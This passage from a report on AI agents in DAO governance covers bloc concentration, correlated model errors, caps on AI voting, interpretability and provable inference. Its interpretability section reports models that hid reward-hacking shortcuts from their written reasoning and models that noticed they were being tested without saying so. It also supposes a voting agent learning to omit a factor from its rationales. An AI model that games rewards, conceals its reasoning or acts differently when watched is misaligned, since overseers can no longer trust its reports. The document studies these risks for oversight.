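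Both statistics can mislead if they treat each wallet as a separate decision-maker. A person with 51% of the tokens can spread them over many wallets and look like a crowd. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, propose grouping voters before measuring anything. They define voting-bloc entropy (VBE) as

VBE(*E*, *P*, *U*, tokens) = *F*(*P*/∼*C*, tokens)

Here *P* is the set of token holders, *E* is a set of elections, and *U* records how much each holder gains or loses from each result. *C* groups holders with closely aligned interests into blocs, and *P*/∼*C* is the resulting list of blocs. *F* measures how evenly the tokens are spread over the blocs. Researchers choose *C* and *F* to suit the case. *F* can be Shannon entropy or min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the largest bloc's share of the tokens.

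If 60 of the 100 wallets start to follow one AI agent while the other 40 decide separately, the statistics by wallet stay the same, because nobody has bought or sold a token.

| | By wallet | By voting bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamoto coefficient | 51 | 1 |
| Shannon entropy | 6.64 bits | 3.10 bits |
| Min-entropy | 6.64 bits | 0.74 bits |

A DAO where one agent wins every vote can still have a Shannon entropy of 3.1 bits, which looks fairly healthy because eight or nine equal blocs would produce about the same value. Min-entropy is the better warning here because it falls below 1 bit exactly when one bloc has a majority.

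Fábrega and colleagues prove that splitting tokens among new wallets leaves the min-entropy version of their measure unchanged. They also show that several common practices centralise a DAO without moving any tokens. People copy influential members when votes are public, and bundling several proposals into one vote makes people who disagree about the parts vote the same way on the whole.

In practice nobody can observe how much each holder values a result, so the researchers inferred it from voting records. They sorted each DAO's voters into three groups according to how similarly they had voted on ten consecutive proposals. They tested the method on Uniswap, which holds an informal vote to build consensus before the binding vote. Voters should therefore be more aligned in the binding vote, and the average min-entropy did fall, from 0.78 to 0.66 bits. This means the largest bloc grew from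 about 58% of the tokens to 63%. A statistic based only on token balances could not have detected this, since the balances may not have changed.

Uniswap's Nakamoto coefficient in the same study is 28, which suggests that 28 separate parties would have to combine to form a majority. Its average min-entropy across all votes is 0.74 bits, which implies that the largest bloc holds about 60% of the tokens. The method exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because sorting everyone into three groups always produces at least one large bloc.

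Voting records also don't reliably show whether people share an AI. Voters who merely agree can have the same records as voters who follow one agent, and most DAO proposals pass almost unanimously. If 5% of proposals are contested, a run of ten contains no contested vote about 60% of the time. Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving popular proposals less weight, which helps but leaves few votes to compare.

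The measure can even improve when an AI takes control. It treats holders who never vote as one bloc, which the researchers call the "inactivity whale". Delegating tokens from this bloc raises the score as long as no delegate becomes too big. Suppose 70 of the 100 wallets are idle and 30 vote independently. If 35 of the idle ones delegate to one AI agent, the largest bloc shrinks from 70 wallets to 35, and min-entropy rises from 0.51 to 1.51 bits. Yet the agent now casts 35 of the 65 votes and decides every result. A DAO that wants to know who controls its decisions should therefore measure blocs among the votes cast.

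### How turnout magnifies a small bloc

People often fail to vote, but an agent can vote every time. If agents hold 5% of the token supply and people vote with another 10%, the agents cast a third of the votes. If the agents all vote the same way, they can reverse any result where people split more closely than 75 to 25. For example, if people favour a proposal by 7% of the supply to 3%, the agents can defeat it by 8% to 7%.

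The same agents would have much less influence in a DAO with higher turnout. If people voted with 40% of the supply, the agents would cast a ninth of the votes and could reverse the result only when people were split more closely than about 56 to 44. Actual turnout is much lower. Xia and colleagues cite an average participation of 6.3% from research by Cong and colleagues, and at that level agents with 5% of the supply would cast 44% of the votes.

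### Why shared errors matter

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now known as the jury theorem. It applies to a yes-or-no question with a right answer. If each voter is more likely right than wrong and they err independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right with probability

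Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to 101

which is about 98%. Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101. If all 101 copy one model that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 60% of the time.

It takes far fewer than 101 copiers to do most of this damage:

| Voters copying the model | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 20 | 73% |
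| 40 | 60% |
| 101 | 60% |

When 40 of 101 voters copy the model and it is wrong, 51 of the other 61 have to be right to outvote them, which almost never happens. A bloc with well under half the votes can therefore decide nearly every result, provided the other voters are independent, so that their votes partly cancel out.

However, a DAO rarely has 101 independent voters. Xia and colleagues cite a study of Compound and Uniswap, two large financial DAOs, in which as few as three to five voters could determine most results. If five independent voters with equal votes are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 68% of the time, so replacing them with one model that is right 75% of the time would be an improvement. The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether a software upgrade contains a bug. When people simply want different things, as they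 may when deciding whether to spend more on art, the danger of a shared model is that its own leanings get too much weight.

Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each member would use alone. For example, if three people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. If all three switch to the same AI, which is right 62% of the time, each of them becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 62%. A voter who looks only at their own accuracy has a reason to switch and won't notice the group's loss.

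A sufficiently good model would make up for the information lost when many voters rely on it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that the argument from information favours several algorithms over one if the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. This finding applies poorly to DAOs, because an employer that misses one good candidate can still hire another, whereas a DAO's vote binds every member to the same result.

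### How often models make the same mistakes

If different models made unrelated mistakes, holders could restore some independence by using different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike between models from the same company. They were also more alike between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

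The same researchers simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to a randomly chosen model. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors. A project that applies to several DAOs for grants could similarly be rejected by all of them if their AI delegates mark down the same features.

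Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the jury theorem on language models directly. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

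*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation (*φ*) of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this number above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Questions that were hard for every judge explained at most about a third of such shortfalls.

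Panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on these tasks. The comparison favours people, because answers were judged against a standard set by other people. But the nine models were still worth only two independent votes on a different test, where they picked the better of two answers and the right choice was fixed in advance.

Questions closer to a DAO's work give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 gave the right answer.

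Many DAO votes depend on a forecast, such as whether a programme will bring in users. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimate the chances of 568 past events, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro compares this with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found for human forecasters. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Even cautious forecasters who reason separately will therefore have correlated errors. A firmer finding is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points. If AI delegates have the same bias, they may overestimate the chance that proposals will deliver what they promise.

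AI could also centralise judgement when people cast their own votes but consult the same few models. Spiro looked for signs of this among human forecasters after the release of ChatGPT and detected no effect. However, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and its forecasters were skilled and more accurate than the models.

These studies cover older models, and none used DAO proposals. They also gave every model the same question without describing an owner, so personal agents with different instructions might disagree more often. An experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, cited in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, gives one reason to doubt this. In games that rewarded players for making different choices, people varied their choices, but language models kept choosing alike.

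### Large delegates or large models

Xia and colleagues write that agents could widen participation in DAOs by making voting less work, or that a few sophisticated agents could come to dominate. The hopeful outcome is close to Buterin's idea, in which holders who now depend on large delegates would each have their own agent.

Personal agents could reduce the power of large delegates, but not of large owners. In most large DAOs the ten largest holders have a majority between them, so they could outvote everyone else whenever they agreed, even if every other holder had a perfect agent. Delegates are more vulnerable because they vote with other people's tokens, often only because those people lack a better option. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) points out that websites such as Tally let holders rank delegates by voting power or number of delegations, but offer little help in finding one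 who shares their views. A personal agent would make that search unnecessary. Small holders would benefit, though, only if they told their agents what they want and the agents voted differently when their owners disagreed.

The other outcome requires less of people, because most holders would only have to accept whichever agent a website offers them. DeGov already lists its own agent first. People may also delegate too readily. Xia and colleagues cite experiments by Campbell and colleagues in which participants delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and groups that could delegate did worse than groups in which everyone voted. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) adds that people who trust an agent too much may stop following both the DAO and the wider economy. They would then be less likely to notice if the agent missed a change in either.

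Given the concentration that Madhwal and colleagues found, a few AI systems would not necessarily dominate a DAO more than today's delegates do. But one model can serve voters in dozens of DAOs at once, so a single misunderstanding or misleading text of the kind Hall tested could affect all of them. An attacker could sway a thousand holders by finding one text that fools their shared agent, instead of having to bribe each holder separately.

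Both predictions could come true at once. Thousands of holders might write their own instructions while nearly all their agents run on three or four models. The outcome would then depend on whether the owner or the model influences the vote more. Researchers could test this by having several models represent the same set of owners on contested DAO proposals, then checking whether votes vary more between owners or between models. The nearest evidence is the study in which four models voted on behalf of imaginary Americans. The models followed their own opinions more often when judging a person's interests than when predicting that person's vote. The hopeful outcome is therefore more plausible if agents try to predict their owners' votes, and the other is more plausible if agents use their own judgement. For now, AI agents have too few votes in most DAOs for either to have happened.

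### A cap on AI voting power

Xia and colleagues propose a limit that they call "bounded influence":

Σ *w*(*a*), over all AI agents ≤ *τ* × Σ *w*(*p*), over all participants

Here *w* is voting weight and *τ* is a fraction that the DAO chooses. They note that no DAO currently enforces such a limit.

As written, the limit applies to all voting power, used or unused. With *τ* at 10%, agents holding 5% of the tokens would be well within it, even if they cast a third of the votes. A DAO could instead apply the limit to votes cast, by scaling down the agents' votes during counting. If people cast 60 votes, agents cast 40 and the limit is 25%, each agent's vote would count as half a vote, giving agents 20 of the 80 votes counted.

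This would hurt the people agents are supposed to help. A small holder who relies on a personal agent would lose half their vote, while a large holder who asks the same model for advice and then votes by hand would lose nothing. The limit also treats a thousand agents with different instructions like one agent with a thousand followers, though only the single agent centralises judgement. A limit for each operator or each model would address that centralisation more directly.

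An operator can evade any such limit by concealing which votes it controls. A signature on a blockchain proves that someone used a certain key, but not whether a person or a program made the decision. If the limit is 5% of the votes, an operator with 20% can divide them among five wallets with 4% each and present these as belonging to unrelated people. Because only honest operators would obey the limit, it could shift power towards dishonest ones. As Xia and colleagues explain, enforcement would require telling AI voters from human ones and preventing one party from posing as many, and no current standard guarantees this.

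Checking that each wallet belongs to a different person would make it harder for an operator to control many wallets secretly, but it would not show who decides how those wallets vote. Event Horizon's members passed such a check and then received agents that voted on their behalf. A DAO could also search voting records for wallets that vote alike, since a measure such as voting-bloc entropy can still detect a bloc that is split across wallets. But the operator can easily evade this by splitting its wallets' votes at random on one-sided proposals, where this does not change the outcome, and having them vote together only when the result is close.

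Hidden wallets do even more harm under quadratic voting, which some DAOs use to limit the influence of large holders. A wallet with *n* tokens gets √*n* votes, so 10,000 tokens carry 100 votes in one wallet but 1,000 if the holder splits them evenly among 100 wallets. An agent with many small followers would gain in the same way without deceiving anyone.

A cap works best on votes that the DAO itself hands out. When Arbitrum cut the pool's delegation to 100,000 ARB, the limit was effective because the tokens came from its own treasury and it knew where they were. A DAO that lends votes to AI delegates could set a maximum for each, though it would have to check that the same operator was not behind two applicants.

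Another way to limit agents is to let people override them by voting themselves. In *Votiverse*, a design for a voting platform (Macrini, 2026), a delegated vote counts only if its owner does not vote, and the platform shows participants how concentrated the delegations are just before they decide. This does not require anyone to distinguish people from programs. An agent therefore has less power on issues that people care about enough to vote on. Macrini leaves open whether a few "super-delegates" would emerge anyway.

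### A choice of models

DAOs could also encourage holders to use different models. The evidence suggests that this reduces shared mistakes less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, it is

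*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The researchers tested 15 models, reading their internal activity to tell which claims they accepted. With one reading method, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the rate of shared mistakes rose slightly. The formula shows why the benefit is small. For two models that each accept 20% of false claims, the same drop in correlation reduces shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to 4.2%.

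When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.9 independent votes, fewer than before. In each of the three most closely correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have been right more than 94.8% of the time. But among models of similar quality, Chen finds that a varied group does better than repeated answers from one model. The gain comes from combining models that fail on different questions, and choosing models from different companies does not guarantee this.

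A choice of models also means that if one company changes or withdraws its model, only some of the votes are affected. Disagreement between models is a useful warning that the majority may be wrong. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right 91% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63% of the time when they did not. A DAO could ask people to review proposals on which the models differ. It should not treat agreement as proof, because the models were wrong in 9% of the cases where they all agreed, while nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

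Offering a choice of models may not achieve much if few people use it, as happened with the voting policies in Vanguard's pilot. Assigning each new user a model at random, with the option to change it, would spread the votes more widely. Varying what the agents read might help even more, since models given the same brief, as Cybergov's are, all lack the information it leaves out.

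## Interpretability: whether anyone can know why an AI voted as it did

When AI models disagree about a proposal, reviewers will want to know why each model voted as it did. Most AI delegates publish what looks like an explanation, and their developers describe them as transparent or interpretable. These words can refer to several different properties, and a DAO can have one without the others.

### One vote, five kinds of transparency

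Suppose a firm called Alder asks a DAO for 50,000 tokens to run a marketing campaign, and an AI delegate with 400,000 delegated tokens votes no.

The blockchain publicly records which address voted, how it voted and with how many tokens, but not the reason for the vote.

The agent also posts a written rationale for its vote, which is that the budget has no milestones. Members can discuss this rationale, but it may not be what produced the vote. Perhaps a firm with a name similar to the applicant's once took a grant from the DAO and delivered nothing, and the model confused the two. The agent votes yes if someone changes only the applicant's name, but still votes no if they keep the name and add milestones.

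A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of the decision, which here was the applicant's name. The two tests are enough to establish that cause, but they don't show how the model connects the name to the earlier failure or which other names would have the same effect. Finding that out requires understanding the calculations the model uses to turn input text into output text.

Even a researcher who understood a model completely could not tell whether the operator had used it for a particular vote. The operator might have switched to a cheaper model that morning or chosen the answer by hand. Attested computation rules this out by proving that a stated model ran on a stated input. The proof would still be valid if the model wrote a misleading rationale for its vote.

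### What DAO-AI and DeGov make visible

*DAO-AI* concludes that AI agents can produce "interpretable, auditable, and empirically grounded signals" for DAOs. The claim that the signals are auditable has some basis, because the system stores its forum scores, voting data and market data in fixed fields. An auditor with those records could check whether the model had received the right information.

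The claim to be "interpretable" depends mostly on the model's written justification. The prompt instructs the model to "weave" counts of positive and negative forum comments into its reason, along with lessons from similar proposals, so it has to mention the comments whether or not they affected its choice. The answer format also puts the chosen option before the justification. If the model filled in the fields in that order, it chose an option before writing its reason.

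The study's results allow a rough check on these reasons, although the paper does not use them for this. Seeing the debate and the running tally changed the agent's choice on only 4% of proposals, so a justification that cites forum sentiment usually cites something the choice did not depend on. The justification can still be true, because the proposal's text and the debate may both favour a yes, and either may be enough alone. But a reader can't tell from the justification which votes the debate did change. *DAO-AI* reports no test of whether the agent's justifications are faithful, and outsiders cannot inspect the internal activity of the agent's model, GPT-4o-mini.

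In its pitch to the IOTA community, DeGov promised that its agent would explain each decision, "bringing transparency to every vote". Although the agent does leave a public record and a rationale, its published formula (40% X poll, 30% comments, 30% on-chain votes) is more useful for predicting votes. Anyone can look up the poll and the on-chain votes, but a language model has to interpret the comments, which are a few replies on social media, some of which may be jokes. If the poll is 55% in favour and the on-chain votes are 45% in favour, the weighted total passes 50% only if the comments count as more than about 48% favourable, so the vote depends on the model's reading of them.

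This also assumes that ordinary software does the arithmetic. If the language model does the weighing itself, the formula is only an instruction, which the model may not follow. Because the RingDAO team holds the agent's key, members also rely on that team to submit the vote the agent chose. The pitch offers a rationale for each vote, but no proof of which model produced it.

### Whether models' stated reasoning is faithful

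The best current evidence comes from AI companies' tests of their own models on tasks other than voting. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch bad behaviour. It differs from a rationale, which an agent writes for the public, and may do so after deciding. Still, if a model leaves important things out of its written reasoning, there is little reason to expect them in its rationale.

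*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. During training, a model receives a score for each answer, and it may learn shortcuts that raise the score without doing the task as intended, which developers call reward hacking. For instance, a model that writes programs might write one that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers.

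According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning at the start of training, and 36.4% by the end. Words related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the answers became 26% more common. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the start.

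This was one small run, with a model that Google does not offer to the public. But the cause is fairly clear, because in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A DAO could create similar pressure unintentionally. If members complain whenever an agent cites an applicant's reputation, and the operator uses these complaints to train the agent further, the agent might learn to stop mentioning reputation while still taking it into account. Members would then like its rationales more, even though they were less faithful. Nobody has demonstrated this in a voting agent, and most operators adjust the prompt instead of training the model, which may not have the same effect.

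Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. More of the work that leads to an answer may now be missing from the text, though these findings don't show that the models misreport their reasons. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that measures it did not yet exist. This ability makes the absence of suspicious reasoning less reassuring, though having it doesn't mean the model uses it to hide anything.

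Members can test an AI's rationales in a way that they can't test a person's, because an AI can vote on the same proposal many times without remembering the last attempt. They could take 200 past proposals, change only the applicant's name and see which votes flip. Among the proposals where the vote flips, they could then count how often the rationale mentions the applicant's identity:

unmentioned rate = flipped votes whose rationale omits the changed feature / all flipped votes

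If 20 votes flip and five of the rationales mention the applicant, 75% leave the applicant out. Members should also run the unchanged proposals several times, since some votes may flip by chance. The test can expose only influences that someone thinks to look for, but it would cost little and needs no access to the model's internal workings.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers once hoped to explain AI models completely, and Anthropic's interpretability team worked for years on breaking a model down into understandable components and describing how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work that can improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, December 2025) describes its move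 from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems directly. DAOs are therefore unlikely to get a full account of how their AI delegates work any time soon.

Partial readings have become more useful. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which hold what it has worked out so far. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a translator for these numbers from two copies of the model. One copy turns an activation *h* into a description in ordinary language. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, producing *ĥ*:

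*h* → description → *ĥ*

Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*, so the description has to carry much of the information in the original numbers. It does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but the researchers found that they became more informative as training went on. Some revealed a user's occupation, which the model had inferred from context. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the translator showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested and did not say so. The researchers supported their audit findings with other methods.

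A translator like this might show that the agent in the Alder example had connected the applicant with a failed grant. But a model can notice something that has no effect on its vote, so members would still have to change the name and see whether the vote changed. The Opus 4.6 result complicates such checks, because an agent that recognises an invented proposal as a test may vote differently on a real one. Testers would therefore do better to make small changes to genuine proposals.

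Other tools include probes, small programs that each search the activations for one pattern. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect a pattern accompanying reward hacking and can run in real time on a large scale. In principle, a DAO could commission a probe for favouritism towards certain applicants. Its builders would first need many votes that they already knew involved favouritism, and these would be hard to find. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a different tool, which reads out the concepts a model is using partway through a calculation, but they ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

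According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text for some of its monitoring of models in everyday use. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. A DAO would also need access to the model's internal activity, which it normally lacks when its agent uses a closed model through a company's website or API. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released translators for several popular open models. A DAO that wants to use them may therefore have to choose an open model, even if a closed one would vote better.

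### Why opacity harms collective decisions

*Slaying the Dragon* warns that opaque decisions weaken accountability and encourage corruption, and that AI decision-making remains largely opaque. Applied to a DAO, this concern amounts to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI delegate's votes can bind members who had no part in choosing them.
2. Members should be able to contest the reasons for those votes, predict later votes and correct the delegate.
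3. To do this, they need to know what produced the votes.
4. An AI delegate gives them only a rationale, which may not be faithful.
5. Therefore, relying on AI delegates makes it harder for members to govern their DAO.

The third premise is only partly true, because contesting, predicting and correcting do not all require a faithful explanation to the same extent.

Members can contest an agent's stated reason regardless of what happened inside the model. If the agent objects that Alder's budget lacks milestones, Alder can add them, and others can judge whether the objection was fair. Appeal courts similarly review a judge's written reasons rather than the judge's private thoughts. However, contesting the agent's reasons achieves nothing if it finds a new objection each time someone answers the last one.

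Members can also predict many votes without knowing the reasons, either from the agent's record or by testing proposals on a copy of the agent. This works well for routine proposals and less well for contested ones, which are rare. A stated rationale that doesn't reflect the agent's actual reasons makes prediction worse than having no rationale. For example, other applicants who read the verdict on Alder would add milestones to their proposals, and some would still be rejected unexpectedly.

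Correcting an agent depends most on having a faithful explanation. An operator who believes the agent's stated rationale might tell it to be less strict about milestones. The agent would then approve some badly planned projects and still reject Alder. Delegators could withdraw their votes, but that would reduce the agent's voting power on every proposal because it is confused about one name.

The argument is therefore strong when members want to repair a delegate or know how it will handle an unusual proposal. It is weaker for everyday votes, and weaker still if members can test a copy of the agent.

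### Voters who owe no reasons

It can also be hard to know why a person voted as they did. A token holder may vote against a proposal because they dislike its author, yet say, and sincerely believe, that their reason was the size of the budget. DAOs count such votes without requiring any reason, so it may seem unfair to expect more of an AI.

Whether a voter owes anyone reasons depends on whose tokens they are using. Ordinary voters use their own and bear part of the loss if the decision is bad. Delegates use other people's, and those people need to know enough to decide whether to keep delegating. Democracies make much the same distinction, in that citizens vote in secret while legislators usually vote in public and have to defend their choices.

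An AI agent that votes only with its owner's tokens owes its owner alone an explanation of its votes. A shared AI delegate owes one to everyone who has delegated to it. Event Horizon's pool owed one to the whole Arbitrum DAO, because the DAO had lent the pool tokens from its treasury.

Human delegates have the same duty, and their rationales may be just as unfaithful. But members have long experience of human motives, and they know to ask whether a delegate has a stake in the firm that wants the money. An AI delegate can react to things that would never sway a person, such as the text in Hall's experiment that a human reader would not have noticed. AI delegates are also much easier to test, so a DAO can reasonably require operators to allow repeated tests of their agents without assuming that people are more honest.

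The distinction between voters and delegates works less well for very large holders. Someone with 30% of the votes is using their own tokens, but they have a large influence on the outcome for everyone else. If the duty to give reasons comes from power over other people, these holders have that duty too, whether or not they use AI. A DAO that demanded explanations from a small AI delegate but not from such a holder would have its priorities wrong.

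### Proving which model ran

Testing a copy of an agent is pointless if the agent that votes uses a different program or model. Karim's Cybergov partly addresses this by running its program on GitHub's public servers, but the program sends its questions to models hosted elsewhere, and members have to trust that the right model replied. Attested computation, using either secure hardware or zero-knowledge proofs, can remove most of the need for that trust.

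With secure hardware, the model runs in a sealed area of a chip, and the chip vouches for what happened there:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets others recognise its signature.
2. The operator loads the model, its instructions and the software that runs them into the sealed area.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of everything in that area.
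4. The model reads the proposal and answers.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the fingerprint to the proposal and the answer.
6. Members check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one that the DAO approved.

This method adds little computation to running the model. However, members have to trust the chip manufacturer, and security researchers with physical access to such chips have extracted keys from several designs.

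A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in the chip with mathematics. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve. The company or person running the model first publishes a commitment *C*, a fingerprint of the model's weights *W*. (The weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training.) When the model receives an input *x* and gives an answer *y*, the software produces a proof of this statement:

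there are weights *W* such that Commit(*W*) = *C* and Model(*W*, *x*) = *y*

Anyone who has *C*, *x*, *y* and the proof can check it. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the proof reveals nothing about the weights, so a company can use the method with a model it keeps secret.

The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists the costs. Its figures refer to tokens, which are word fragments, and to the Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor.

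| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | about 110 word fragments a second on one chip |
| Chip time compared with just running the model | about 72 times on average, 94 times at the heaviest load |
| Size of the proof for 1,024 word fragments | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof on an ordinary processor | 17 to 21 seconds |

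Constantin reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 word fragments, while FlashProve takes about nine seconds. At more than 70 times the normal price, proofs would still be too expensive for most companies that answer millions of questions a day, but a DAO delegate may vote only a few times a week. At the measured speed, one chip would take about three minutes to produce a proof covering 20,000 word fragments, enough for a long proposal and much of the debate. Inputs of that length might slow it down, but even an hour would be acceptable for a decision about a large grant.

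Other obstacles matter more to DAOs. The proof is far too large for an ordinary Ethereum transaction, so a smart contract could not check it before accepting a vote. Members would have to download the proof and check it themselves, although a single member who did so could alert the rest to a problem. If the agent uses a closed model, the company that runs the model has to supply the proofs. FlashProve is still a prototype, and Pogorelec notes that its developers don't promise that their paper, computer-checked security proofs and running code all describe exactly the same system.

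Even a perfect proof shows only that a particular model gave a particular answer to a particular input. In the Alder example, it would show that the operator had not made up the answer. The proof would be just as valid if the model had confused two firms' names, if its brief had left out half the budget, or if its instructions told it to favour the operator's friends. Members could notice a bad brief or bad instructions if the operator published the whole input. They would have to run tests to find the confusion over names, and judge for themselves whether voting no was a good decision.

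A language model may answer differently each time it runs, so an operator could also run it ten times and publish a proof only for the answer it liked. To prevent this, the DAO could set the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. It could take them from a block added to the blockchain after the proposal becomes final, so that nobody could know them in advance. The proof would then also have to show that the model used these numbers.

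The main benefit of attested computation for interpretability is indirect. If members know which model and instructions produced a vote, they can test the same combination and be confident that the results apply to the agent that voted.

### Secret votes and public scrutiny

Buterin's privacy tools would protect voters from bribery by hiding their votes, but scrutiny of a delegate requires that its votes be visible. If an AI delegate voted in secret, its operator could sell the vote and then publish a convincing rationale for the opposite choice.

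Treating ordinary voters and delegates differently resolves much of this conflict. A personal agent can vote in secret, because only its owner needs to check it, while a shared delegate should vote in public. Public voting makes a shared delegate an attractive target for bribery, because one payment to the operator could buy thousands of people's votes and the briber could see that the operator had delivered. Attested computation helps, since an operator who overrode the approved agent would have no valid proof to show. The operator could still take a bribe to slant the agent's brief, which is another reason to publish the input.

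Compromises between secret and public voting can still let a briber check how a delegate voted. If only the people who delegated to it could see its votes, a briber could delegate a single token to see them. Publishing the votes after the count would stop others from copying the delegate, but a briber could wait for publication before paying.

Proof of what a personal agent ran can undermine the secret ballot. A holder who wanted to sell their vote could give their agent the briber's instructions and then hand over the proof that it had followed them. A safer proof would confirm that an approved model had produced the encrypted vote from the holder's instructions, without revealing the instructions or the vote. The secret numbers used in the encryption would also have to be hidden from the holder, because a briber could use them to confirm the vote. Secure hardware could hide those numbers,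 but the DAO would then be relying on the chip's manufacturer again.

The conflict is hardest to resolve when the material is confidential, as with the job applications that AI models would read in a sealed environment under Buterin's plan. Members could not see what the model had read, and a detailed rationale might reveal it. A proof could confirm that the approved model had judged the application, but members could not change the name on the application and run the model again. A DAO might let a few reviewers run such tests inside the sealed environment and publish only how often an irrelevant change altered the result. Members would have to trust the reviewers, but they could find out whether the agent treats applicants alike without reading anyone's application.

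## Accountability: who can stop an AI agent and who answers for it

Other voters can outvote an AI delegate that misreads a proposal, but an agent that holds the key to a wallet can move the money with its signature alone. A DAO could also let an agent change settings, such as how much customers may borrow against their deposits, and one wrong setting can cost more than any single payment.

Mistakes are expensive because blockchain transactions are final. A bank can sometimes recall a mistaken transfer, but a blockchain payment with a valid signature stands, even if a thief signed it or a program signed it by mistake. The DAO can ask the recipient to return the money or ask an exchange to freeze it. Undoing the transaction itself would take broad agreement among the people who run the network. Ethereum's community did this in 2016 after an attacker took about $50 million from an early DAO,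 and the dispute split the network in two.

### Two agents that lost money

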